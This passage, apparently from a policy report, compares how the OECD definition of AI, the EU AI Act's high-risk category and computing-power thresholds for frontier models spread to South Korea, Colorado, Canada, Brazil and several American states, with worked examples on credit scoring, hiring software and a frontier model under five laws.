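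Researchers could send the same dangerous requests to the same model from accounts inside and outside the EU. If the protections were weaker outside, Christoph would be right about those protections. We could conclude much less from identical results, since a company may have built the safeguards for its own reasons before the EU asked for them.

A better test would follow companies over time. The EU's power to enforce its rules for these models began in August 2026. If developers that signed the code then added safeguards worldwide, and those that refused, such as Meta, did not, that would support Iradukunda. The comparison would be rough, because there are few such developers and the cautious ones may have been more willing to sign. Internal records showing that an EU requirement delayed an American release would be stronger evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

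Companies' safety documents could also spread between countries. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) asked whether companies would prepare these documents for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators could also use. He proposed a standard summary of each evaluation, giving the model version, the testers' access and the methods, so that an official in Tokyo or Canberra could rely on it without repeating the tests. If regulators there accepted such reports, European documentation would become a common format, though those regulators would still need their own powers to act on a bad result.

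Companies can also choose not to release a product in Europe. In 2024 Meta released models that could interpret images but withheld them from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

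## The shared definition of an AI system

Few governments have imitated the EU's AI Act as a whole, but its definition of an AI system closely resembles those in a Council of Europe treaty and in South Korean and American law. The shared wording comes mainly from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the group of mostly wealthy democracies that also wrote the 1980 privacy guidelines.

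### What the definition covers

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* has included a definition of an AI system since its adoption in May 2019, and the OECD Council revised the definition on 8 November 2023. A program that examines chest X-rays and marks possible tumours can illustrate each element of the current definition.

- *Machine-based.* The program runs on a computer.
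- *Explicit or implicit objectives.* A programmer may write down the goal of finding tumours, or the program may pick it up from thousands of scans that radiologists have already marked.
- *Inference.* The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The X-ray program works out which patterns suggest a tumour.
- *Outputs.* These include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Here the output is a prediction.
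- *Influence.* The outputs can affect physical or virtual environments, for instance when a doctor orders a biopsy.

A second sentence adds that AI systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. The X-ray program therefore counts as AI even if a doctor checks every result and the program never changes after the hospital installs it.

The 2019 version described a system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The revision dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives, and it added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. It also added references to the system's input, which can come from people or machines, and to the way some systems keep changing after release. It replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, partly to match other international texts.

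The revision also changed the verb. The 2019 text only required a system to "make" predictions, so a program that followed rules written by a person could qualify. The revised text requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, which is arguably a narrower definition.

### How the wording travelled

The table compares the OECD's two versions with five laws and treaties.

| Text | Objectives | What the system does | Outputs named | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
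|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Makes outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Autonomy varies |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Human-defined | Makes outputs | Same as OECD 2019 | Neither |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Infers how to generate outputs | Adds content | Both vary |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Infers how to generate outputs | Same as OECD 2023 | Autonomy varies; system "may exhibit" adaptiveness |
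| Council of Europe convention, Article 2, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Infers how to generate outputs | Same as OECD 2023 | Both vary |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Infers how to generate outputs | Same as OECD 2023 | Neither |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, 2024 | Given | Infers outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Both vary |

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted the OECD definition almost unchanged. Its treaty says that a system's outputs "may" influence an environment, where the OECD text says they "can". The treaty's explanatory report names the OECD text as the source, which is direct evidence of borrowing.

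The OECD definition mentions autonomy as something that varies between AI systems. The EU moved it into the main sentence of the definition, which requires a system to be designed to work with some degree of autonomy.

South Korea's law combines the two OECD versions. It uses the newer verb and the newer reference to adaptiveness, but keeps the older word "real" to describe environments. It leaves content out of the list of outputs because it defines generative AI separately. It also defines artificial intelligence itself, as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgement, and requires an AI system to be based on it. The OECD text has no such requirement.

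The OECD and the EU took wording from each other because the same governments were negotiating both texts at once. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, took the phrase about human-defined objectives from the OECD's 2019 text but added "content" to the list of outputs. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 had "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". "Content" and both of these phrases appeared in the OECD text five months later. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the EU was then expected to adopt the revised definition, and the EU adopted nearly the same wording.

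Japan agreed to the OECD's definition but did not use it in its 2025 AI law, which covers technology that artificially reproduces human cognition, reasoning and judgement and does not mention inference from inputs or environments. Canada came closer to using the definition. Its 2022 bill listed techniques such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, and in 2023 the government proposed replacing the list with wording nearer to the OECD's, but the bill died in January 2025. The Commission's 2021 draft also relied on a list of techniques, which the EU dropped during the negotiations.

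### Why it spread so easily

The definition was a joint product from the start. In May 2018 an OECD committee of national officials decided to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 members from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Officials approved a draft in March, ministers adopted it in May, and the G20 welcomed principles drawn from it in June. The 2023 revision was quicker, and the Council approved it 23 days after the committee did. Governments that later put the text into law were using wording their own officials had helped to write. The Anglosphere networks follow the same pattern, but with far fewer members.

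The definition was also easy to agree on because OECD recommendations are mostly not binding, though JD Supra's *AI Watch* describes them as political commitments that members are expected to try to carry out. A definition in a recommendation imposes no duty on any company. Each parliament sets those duties later and is free to choose different ones.

The third reason is trade. A company that sells the same software in Paris, Seoul and Denver would rather have its lawyers decide only once whether it counts as AI. The preamble to the EU Act gives similar reasons, legal certainty and wide acceptance, for staying close to international work. The benefit is modest, since matching the EU's definition does not make it easier to sell there.

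Drafters also copy because it saves effort. Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) interviewed American legislative staff and policy drafters for *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from the Aspen Institute's technology programme. They found that laws with very different aims reuse one another's definitions, often whole, and that drafters can rarely see which related terms have been dropped. The handbook traces nearly every current definition of AI in law to one of four families: the OECD's definition, a 2018 US defence statute with five alternative tests, the EU's definition of general-purpose AI, and a 2019 American bill on "automated decision systems".

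The 2019 bill avoids the problem of defining AI because it covers systems based on what they decide, regardless of how they work. As Cavello and colleagues point out, its definition needed no update when ChatGPT appeared. The OECD wording that Congress had copied did need an update, but Congress did not make one. Federal law still has the 2019 text, which refers to human-defined objectives and does not mention content. A chatbot probably qualifies anyway, since it works by predicting words, but American law leaves open a point that the OECD thought worth settling.

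### A credit score under two texts

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a simple formula that has eight variables. A computer has fitted the formula to 50,000 past loans by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here estimates the probability of default from facts such as income and missed payments.

The American statute very probably covers the bank's lending formula. The formula is machine-based, the bank set its objective, and its output is a prediction that influences a lending decision. The statute also describes AI systems as turning what they perceive into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and fitting a regression does that. The statute is less likely to cover a points table that a loan officer wrote from experience.

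It is debatable whether the formula also counts as an AI system under the EU Act. The bank's computer inferred from data how to produce the score, which seems to meet the definition, but the preamble excludes simpler traditional software. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, methods such as linear and logistic regression can infer, but they fall outside the definition when their use amounts to basic data processing. That passage is about mathematical optimisation, so lawyers can argue over whether it covers a credit score. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Act lists the scoring of people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses, which supports including the formula. Many lenders still use regression, so excluding it would remove much of what that entry covers. The 2021 draft would have avoided the argument, because its list of techniques included statistical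 approaches.

The legal consequences differ more than the definitions. An American bank whose system meets the statutory definition has no duties under the National AI Initiative Act, which mainly organises federal research. A European bank whose system meets the definition in Article 3(1) faces the heaviest duties that the EU AI Act places on any lawful system. The EU has therefore worked hard to clarify the edges of the definition, in a preamble and in guidelines that a foreign parliament copying Article 3(1) would probably leave out.

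### "Super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He said American documents would use "super intelligence" from then on, and that he hoped other countries' documents would too (Walker, 2026, *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The only consultation the order cites is a poll of his social media followers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

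The executive order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It defines the term as "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in the 2020 statute. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants remain unchanged, and that federal law covers the same technologies unless Congress amends it.

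The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to submit proposed legislation. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the proposal had to address a federal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to existing references to AI. The deadline was 28 November. No proposal appears to have been published by early December, although Kratsios could have submitted one privately.

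Federal agencies have mostly complied with the rebrand, but not consistently, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, a Newsweek report of 6 December. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an international initiative on AI supply chains, describes it as a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary American standards for AI, has said it is updating its communications, and the government's centre for testing AI models has a new name.

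Others have refused. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that from next year Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence in the usual sense.

Allied governments could use the new term in press releases immediately, but changing their laws would take longer. The EU would need its Parliament and member states to amend the AI Act. The OECD makes recommendations by mutual agreement, so the United States cannot change the term in its 2019 recommendation alone. It is too early to tell whether allied officials will accept the term in joint statements.

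### Does a new label change the scope?

For now, the order does not change what the term covers, because it adopts the existing legal definition in full. If the American statute covers the bank's eight-variable formula, the formula is now called "super intelligence" in federal correspondence but is subject to the same rules as in August.

The label could matter if Congress moved it into the statutes, even if the definition stayed the same. American courts sometimes let the ordinary meaning of a word limit its legal definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention because she spread irritant chemicals on the door and letterbox of her husband's lover. The law's definition of a chemical weapon was broad enough to include them, but the Supreme Court ruled for her, partly because nobody would normally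 describe what she did as using a chemical weapon. A bank could similarly argue that a statute on super intelligence doesn't cover a credit score.

Documents shared with other governments are already at risk because the word has an established meaning: AI that surpasses human abilities, which some American politicians want to ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, and its definition covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The federal government would then have two nearly identical terms, one for a crime and the other for a category of software that includes spam filters.

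Suppose an American and a Japanese agency agree to tell each other about serious incidents involving "SI". An American official applying the order's definition would report faulty software for detecting benefit fraud. The Japanese translation would most naturally be *chō-chinō*, the established word for intelligence beyond the human level, and an official in Tokyo who read it that way would report hardly anything. Both would be complying with the agreement. Wiley warns of a similar divergence between federal terminology and international industry standards. The two agencies could prevent the mismatch in their reports by writing the OECD definition into the agreement, whichever term they use.

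## The high-risk category for AI uses

The EU's AI Act imposes few duties on most software it defines as AI systems unless that software also counts as *high-risk*. South Korea, Colorado, Canada and Brazil have each drafted a similar category, sometimes called "high-impact", but none kept all of the EU's safeguards.

### Four tiers and two routes

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, describes four levels of risk.

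1. *Unacceptable.* The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or of children, began on 2 December 2026.
2. *High.* Companies may sell and use these systems if they meet a long list of requirements.
3. *Limited.* Companies mainly have to be open about the use of AI, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
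4. *Minimal.* Everything else, such as AI in video games, has no specific duties.

General-purpose models have their own rules, which depend on the model and not on its use.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside inspection, such as many medical devices. The second covers listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The Commission can add uses within those areas but not new areas.

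The company that develops a listed system can decide that the system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The company must write down its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to the authorities on request. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates them from their personal data.

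### What high-risk status triggers

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives most of them to the provider.

1. *Risk management.* The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and tests the system against measures chosen in advance. It repeats this throughout the system's life.
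2. *Data and records.* Training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for bias in it. The system must log events automatically, and the provider keeps the technical documents for ten years.
3. *Human oversight.* The design must let a person understand the system's output, override it and stop the system.
4. *Conformity assessment.* Before sale, the provider must show that the system meets the requirements. For most of the listed uses it checks its own work, and outside inspectors are mainly for biometric systems and regulated products.
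5. *Registration.* The provider enters a listed system in the EU database.

Deployers must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. They must also keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Private employers usually do not have to make this assessment.

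According to the penalties chapter in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent. For small firms, the lower of the two figures applies.

### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It delayed the duties for the listed uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

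The preamble gives late technical standards and late national authorities as the reasons. Standards matter because a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the others.

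The high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market before the deadline unless their design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, selling one unit before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A provider could therefore launch a product in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the system is meant for public authorities, however, its provider and users must comply by August 2030.

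The Omnibus's other changes loosened some rules and tightened others. It softened the duty to train staff in AI, gave mid-sized companies some of the concessions for small ones, and moved AI in machinery into separate legislation. It also added the ban on sexual images and strengthened the Commission's powers of investigation. The Commission had proposed ending registration for companies that exempt their own systems, but the final law kept it and shortened the form.

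### Four versions abroad

The clearest evidence of copying comes from Colorado. Its 2024 law defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, housing or health care. It exempted systems meant to "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", a phrase that also appears in the EU's exemptions and is unlikely to have been written twice independently. The wording probably reached Colorado through a group led by James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, in which legislators from many American states had been working on common ideas.

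Colorado copied the exemption without its limits, so a company there could use it for a system that profiles people and did not have to register its decision.

The evidence that Canada borrowed its category from the EU is mixed. Coringrato (2025), in *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, writes that the Canadian bill of 2022 "directly pulled from" the EU Act, but quotes no drafter. The government's 2023 companion document is better evidence, because it lists the EU Act, the OECD principles and an American risk framework as norms that the bill was designed to match. But Canada also had its own model, a 2019 directive that sorted federal agencies' automated decisions into four levels of impact. The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, which the government never wrote because the bill lapsed first.

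South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its high-impact category covers systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including health care, hiring and lending. Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, sees it as following the example of the EU and Colorado laws, but this is a commentator's opinion. The overlap in fields is weak evidence of borrowing, since any legislator considering where software could do harm would think of hospitals and banks. Earlier Korean bills used the EU's term, "high-risk", which is somewhat better evidence.

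The Korean list covers the assessment of students only up to secondary school, according to CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, while the EU's covers education at every level. But the Korean government can add new fields by decree.

Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The jurists who wrote the first draft surveyed foreign regulation in a report of more than 900 pages, so they certainly knew of the EU's proposal. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which classifies AI laws by structure, groups the Brazilian and Canadian bills with the EU Act because all three regulate both particular uses and the technology itself.

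The table gives Colorado's law as passed in 2024 and Canada's bill as introduced in 2022, except where it mentions later amendments.

| | EU | South Korea | Colorado | Canada | Brazil (Senate text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records | Documents and automatic logs | Documents | Documents | Documents | Documents and automatic logs |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes | Appeal to a person, if feasible | In amendments proposed in 2023 | Yes |
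| Formal check before sale | Yes, usually by the provider | Voluntary certification | No | No | No |
| Public register | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Public services, credit, life and health insurance | Company must try | Yearly | In amendments proposed in 2023 | Yes |
| Who decides what is high-risk | Provider, which must register any exemption | Company, which can ask the ministry | Company | Company, under rules never written | Company, though regulators can reclassify |
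| Maximum fine for breaching these duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about $20,000) | $20,000 per violation | C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | R$50 million per violation, and at most 2% of Brazilian revenue |
| Delay or grace period | Duties moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | No fines until at least January 2027 | Moved from February to June 2026, then replaced | Lapsed in January 2025 | Most duties start two years after enactment |

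All four copies kept risk management and record-keeping. None made the formal check before sale compulsory, and only Brazil's kept a public register.

### Japan and Britain

Japan and Britain chose not to copy the category. Japan's AI law of May 2025 has no risk tiers and no fines. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice.

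Britain's approach, set out in a 2023 white paper, leaves AI to existing regulators, who are supposed to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* points out that this created no legally binding requirements. A non-government bill in the House of Lords would have set up a central AI authority.

Employers in both countries must still obey other laws. In Britain, equality and data protection law apply to a hiring tool that discriminates. But these laws work mostly after the fact and depend on a rejected applicant suspecting that software was the cause.

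### Ranking job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score out of 100. An employer with 400 staff uses it to rank 600 applicants and interviews the top 20. A recruiter glances at the ranking but rarely changes it. One applicant, who took six years off work to care for a parent, ranks 212th.

*In the EU*, the software is high-risk, because the list includes tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The provider could not use the exemption for preparatory tasks, because the software profiles the applicants. From December 2027 the provider would have to check whether its data was representative, and might find that the software penalises career breaks. It would also have to assess its own compliance and register the software. The employer would have to put a trained person in charge and tell the applicant about the software. She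 could ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. None of this would apply if the provider had sold the same version before the deadline.

South Korea's list of high-impact AI uses includes hiring, but the provider decides whether its product qualifies. It can argue that the product does not, because a recruiter makes the final decision. If the product does qualify, the provider needs a risk management plan, a way to explain results, human supervision and documentation. The law's duties fall on companies that supply AI products and services. An employer that merely uses bought-in software generally counts as a "user". The provider must give the employer a notice, but the employer does not have to pass it on to the applicant.

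*In Colorado*, the 2024 law would have treated the ranking as a substantial factor in an employment decision. The employer would have had to assess the software's impact every year and tell the applicant about it beforehand. After rejecting her, it would have had to give the reasons, let her correct wrong information and, if feasible, let her appeal to a person. Employers with fewer than 50 staff would have been exempt from some of these duties if they did not train the system on their own data.

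Colorado never applied that law. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The applicant keeps the notice, the explanation, the chance to correct her data and a route to human review. The new law drops the yearly impact assessment and the general duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. She could still challenge her own ranking, but nobody would have to check whether the software ranks carers badly in general.

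### Are lighter copies better?

The EU's experience is the best argument for a lighter law. Even with 27 governments, two standards bodies and a large civil service, it could not prepare the high-risk rules on time. A smaller country that copied all of them would probably have had even more trouble, and companies would have faced requirements that no official could explain. Small firms also bear a heavier burden, since writing the documents costs a ten-person start-up nearly as much as it costs a large company.

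A lighter law also lets a government learn from experience. The EU's high-risk duties have never applied, so other countries do not yet have results to judge them by. South Korea set up a help desk for companies when its law took effect, and a year of answering their questions may show the ministry which duties are unclear.

Critics reply that a lighter copy often keeps the label but loses what makes it effective. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government weakened the law by postponing its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes the ministry as saying that the grace period was meant to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". *Comparing Apples to Oranges* also warns that people who hear of "AI regulation" may wrongly believe that strict rules protect them.

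Accounts of the Korean grace period differ. Yoo's *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (2026) and the Korean law firm Shin & Kim report that it covers investigations as well as fines and will last at least a year. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* says that the ministry can still inspect companies and order corrections. The Korean accounts are probably closer to the ministry's practice, but both could be right if the ministry has kept its powers and promised to use them sparingly.

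Even after the grace period, a large company could treat the fine as a minor expense. AlgeriaTech lists missing notices, refused inspections and ignored orders as grounds for fines, but not poor risk management. A company with no risk plan would therefore be fined only if the ministry found out and ordered it to write one, and the company ignored the order.

These arguments are stronger for some safeguards than for others. Shorter forms for small firms reduce protection only slightly. Registration matters more because companies usually classify their own systems and profit from a low classification, so outsiders need some way to notice a wrong one. South Korea and Colorado both let companies classify their own systems without requiring them to tell anyone the result. Registration is also cheap, so the burden on small firms is a poor reason to leave it out.

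### When the original changes

South Korea now enforces its version of the category, though gently, before the EU enforces the original. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that in December 2025, a month after the Commission proposed its delay, the Korean ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties. The ministry instead promised flexible enforcement and a pause in fines. Korean law is not tied to the EU's timetable, and Seoul has little reason to follow it because no adequacy decision for AI is at stake.

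Domestic pressure explains Colorado's retreat better than Europe's retreat does, although Colorado's came six months after the Commission's proposal. Technology companies had opposed the law from the start, and in December 2025 President Trump criticised it by name in an executive order against state AI rules.

Countries that copied the high-risk category lose practical help because of the European delay. Officials in Seoul could have used European standards, guidance and early decisions to judge whether a hiring tool's data is representative. Most of that material will not exist before 2028, so they will have to develop their own tests, and South Korea and the EU may apply their rules differently even where the wording is the same.

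The original Act may change again. Raposo, who thinks it demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU only gained time. Critics who agree have until December 2027 to press for deeper cuts.

A parliament that copies the high-risk category now has to choose between the 2024 text and the amended one. The amended text includes the generous rule for systems already on sale, so if a country adopted it with a late start date, a company could launch its ranking software before that date and keep selling it under the old rules as long as the design stayed the same.

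## Computing-power thresholds for frontier models

The high-risk category depends on what people use an AI system for. A general-purpose model has many uses, such as drafting contracts and debugging software, so lawmakers needed another way to identify the models that might be most dangerous. The EU, South Korea and three American states all use the amount of computation that went into training the model.

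### Counting operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The thresholds apply to the total number of these operations used in training. Some official documents and commentaries mistakenly describe them as speeds, in operations per second.

A company can estimate the total number of operations from its hardware. Suppose it runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is roughly 3 x 10^25 operations.

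The computing power used to train a language model can be estimated from the size of the model and its training data. For a typical model, the total number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3 x 10^25 operations.

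Training computation appeals to lawmakers as a measure because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. A company that has reserved its chips also knows the approximate figure before training ends, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Computation was a reasonable guide to ability, since the models trained with the most of it were usually the most capable. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach for now.

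### Copying the figure from a revoked order

The United States set the first important threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about three times the total in the example above. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which it would then have to update regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished setting those conditions.

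The EU was negotiating its rules for general-purpose models when the order came out. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the American figure became a benchmark for the negotiators. They set their own threshold ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose.

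California's legislature used the federal order's threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, while the order was still in force. The bill covered models above the threshold that had also cost more than $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025, eight months after the order was revoked, he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the training-cost requirement. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

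New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, as SB 1047 had. Legislators rewrote it in 2026 to use California's revenue test instead. Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely mirroring California's.

The wording confirms that the figure came from the federal order. The order and the state laws all count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU Act counts only floating-point operations. A legislature working independently would have had little reason to include integer operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also traces the Illinois figure to the order.

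American states are not allied governments, but they show how a computing-power threshold can spread without a treaty or pressure from a higher level of government. The Trump administration in fact opposed state AI laws. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), the three state laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". Dunne also describes a draft federal bill of June 2026 that builds on them. If Congress passed a bill with the states' definition, the 10^26 threshold would return to federal law.

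There is direct evidence of copying in South Korea, an ally. Its AI Basic Act left the threshold to a decree. In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explained that the ministry had chosen 10^26 in view of regulatory trends abroad, "such as the U.S." standard. A note in the draft cites the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26. The US federal order had been revoked ten months earlier, so the remaining American standard was the California law, which Governor Newsom had signed six weeks before. The ministry knew of both figures and chose the one that covers fewer models, which fits its stated aim of promoting the industry more than regulating it.

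CSIS doubts that any of this was a Brussels effect. It argues that the rules developed together because the same companies, campaigners and academics advised several governments. The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another group on the code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Shared advisers could explain why every government chose to count computation, but each legislature seems to have made its own choice between 10^25 and 10^26.

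| Rule | Training computation | Second condition | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 | None (10^23 for mainly biological data) | October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None, but the developer can contest | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
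| South Korea's decree | 10^26 or more | Cutting-edge technology, and likely wide and significant impact on fundamental rights | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Filing from January 2027; safety framework and audit from January 2028 |

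Models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### One model under five laws

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a language model with 3 x 10^25 operations and plans to sell it in all five places in March 2027.

At this point only the EU's rules apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because the company reserved enough chips for the whole run, the two weeks can start before training ends. It may argue to the Commission that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It does not need permission to continue, but unless the Commission accepts the argument, it has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

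The company then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it based on the results. This takes another 8 x 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.1 x 10^26. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and California's law both count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The model now exceeds every threshold in the table.

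In California, the company must publish a report about the model by the time it is released. Because its revenue exceeds $500 million, the company must also publish a safety framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. New York's law uses the same definitions and also applies.

In Illinois, the company first has to file a statement with the state's emergency management agency, naming its owners and contact people, and pay a share of the agency's costs. Operating without this statement can cost $1,000 a day. Starting in 2028, the company must also have a safety framework and hire an independent auditor.

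South Korea's safety requirements apply to a model only if it reaches the 10^26 threshold, is state of the art, and has the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A company that concludes its model meets all three conditions has three months to send the ministry documents on its safety measures. Whether the ministry would penalise a late submission depends on how long it extends the grace period.

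With revenue of only $200 million, the company would still have to publish a basic report in the American states and tell the authorities about serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. Revenue is a sensible test of whether a company can afford the paperwork but a poor test of danger, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet could train an equally powerful model and face only the lighter duties.

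The answer changes again if a different company does the reinforcement learning. In Illinois the second company would become the frontier developer, because the original run counts towards its total. The Commission's guidelines normally treat a company that modifies a model as a provider once it uses more than a third of the original computation. A third of 3 x 10^25 is 10^25, so the second company would be far above that. Korean guidance also uses a third, but of the model's parameters. The Korean officials may have borrowed the fraction from the Commission, though a third is also an obvious number to choose.

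### Protections around the figure

A fixed computing-power threshold will sometimes cover a harmless model and miss a dangerous one. It also goes out of date. Rules can include ways to correct each of these problems.

| Protection | US order | EU | South Korea | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can argue that its model should be exempt | No | Yes | In effect, through the other two conditions | No | No |
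| Officials can add a model below the line | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Updating the figure | Commerce Department had to update it | Commission must amend it when necessary | Government can amend the decree | State department recommends changes each year | Recommendations "if any", yearly from 2029 |

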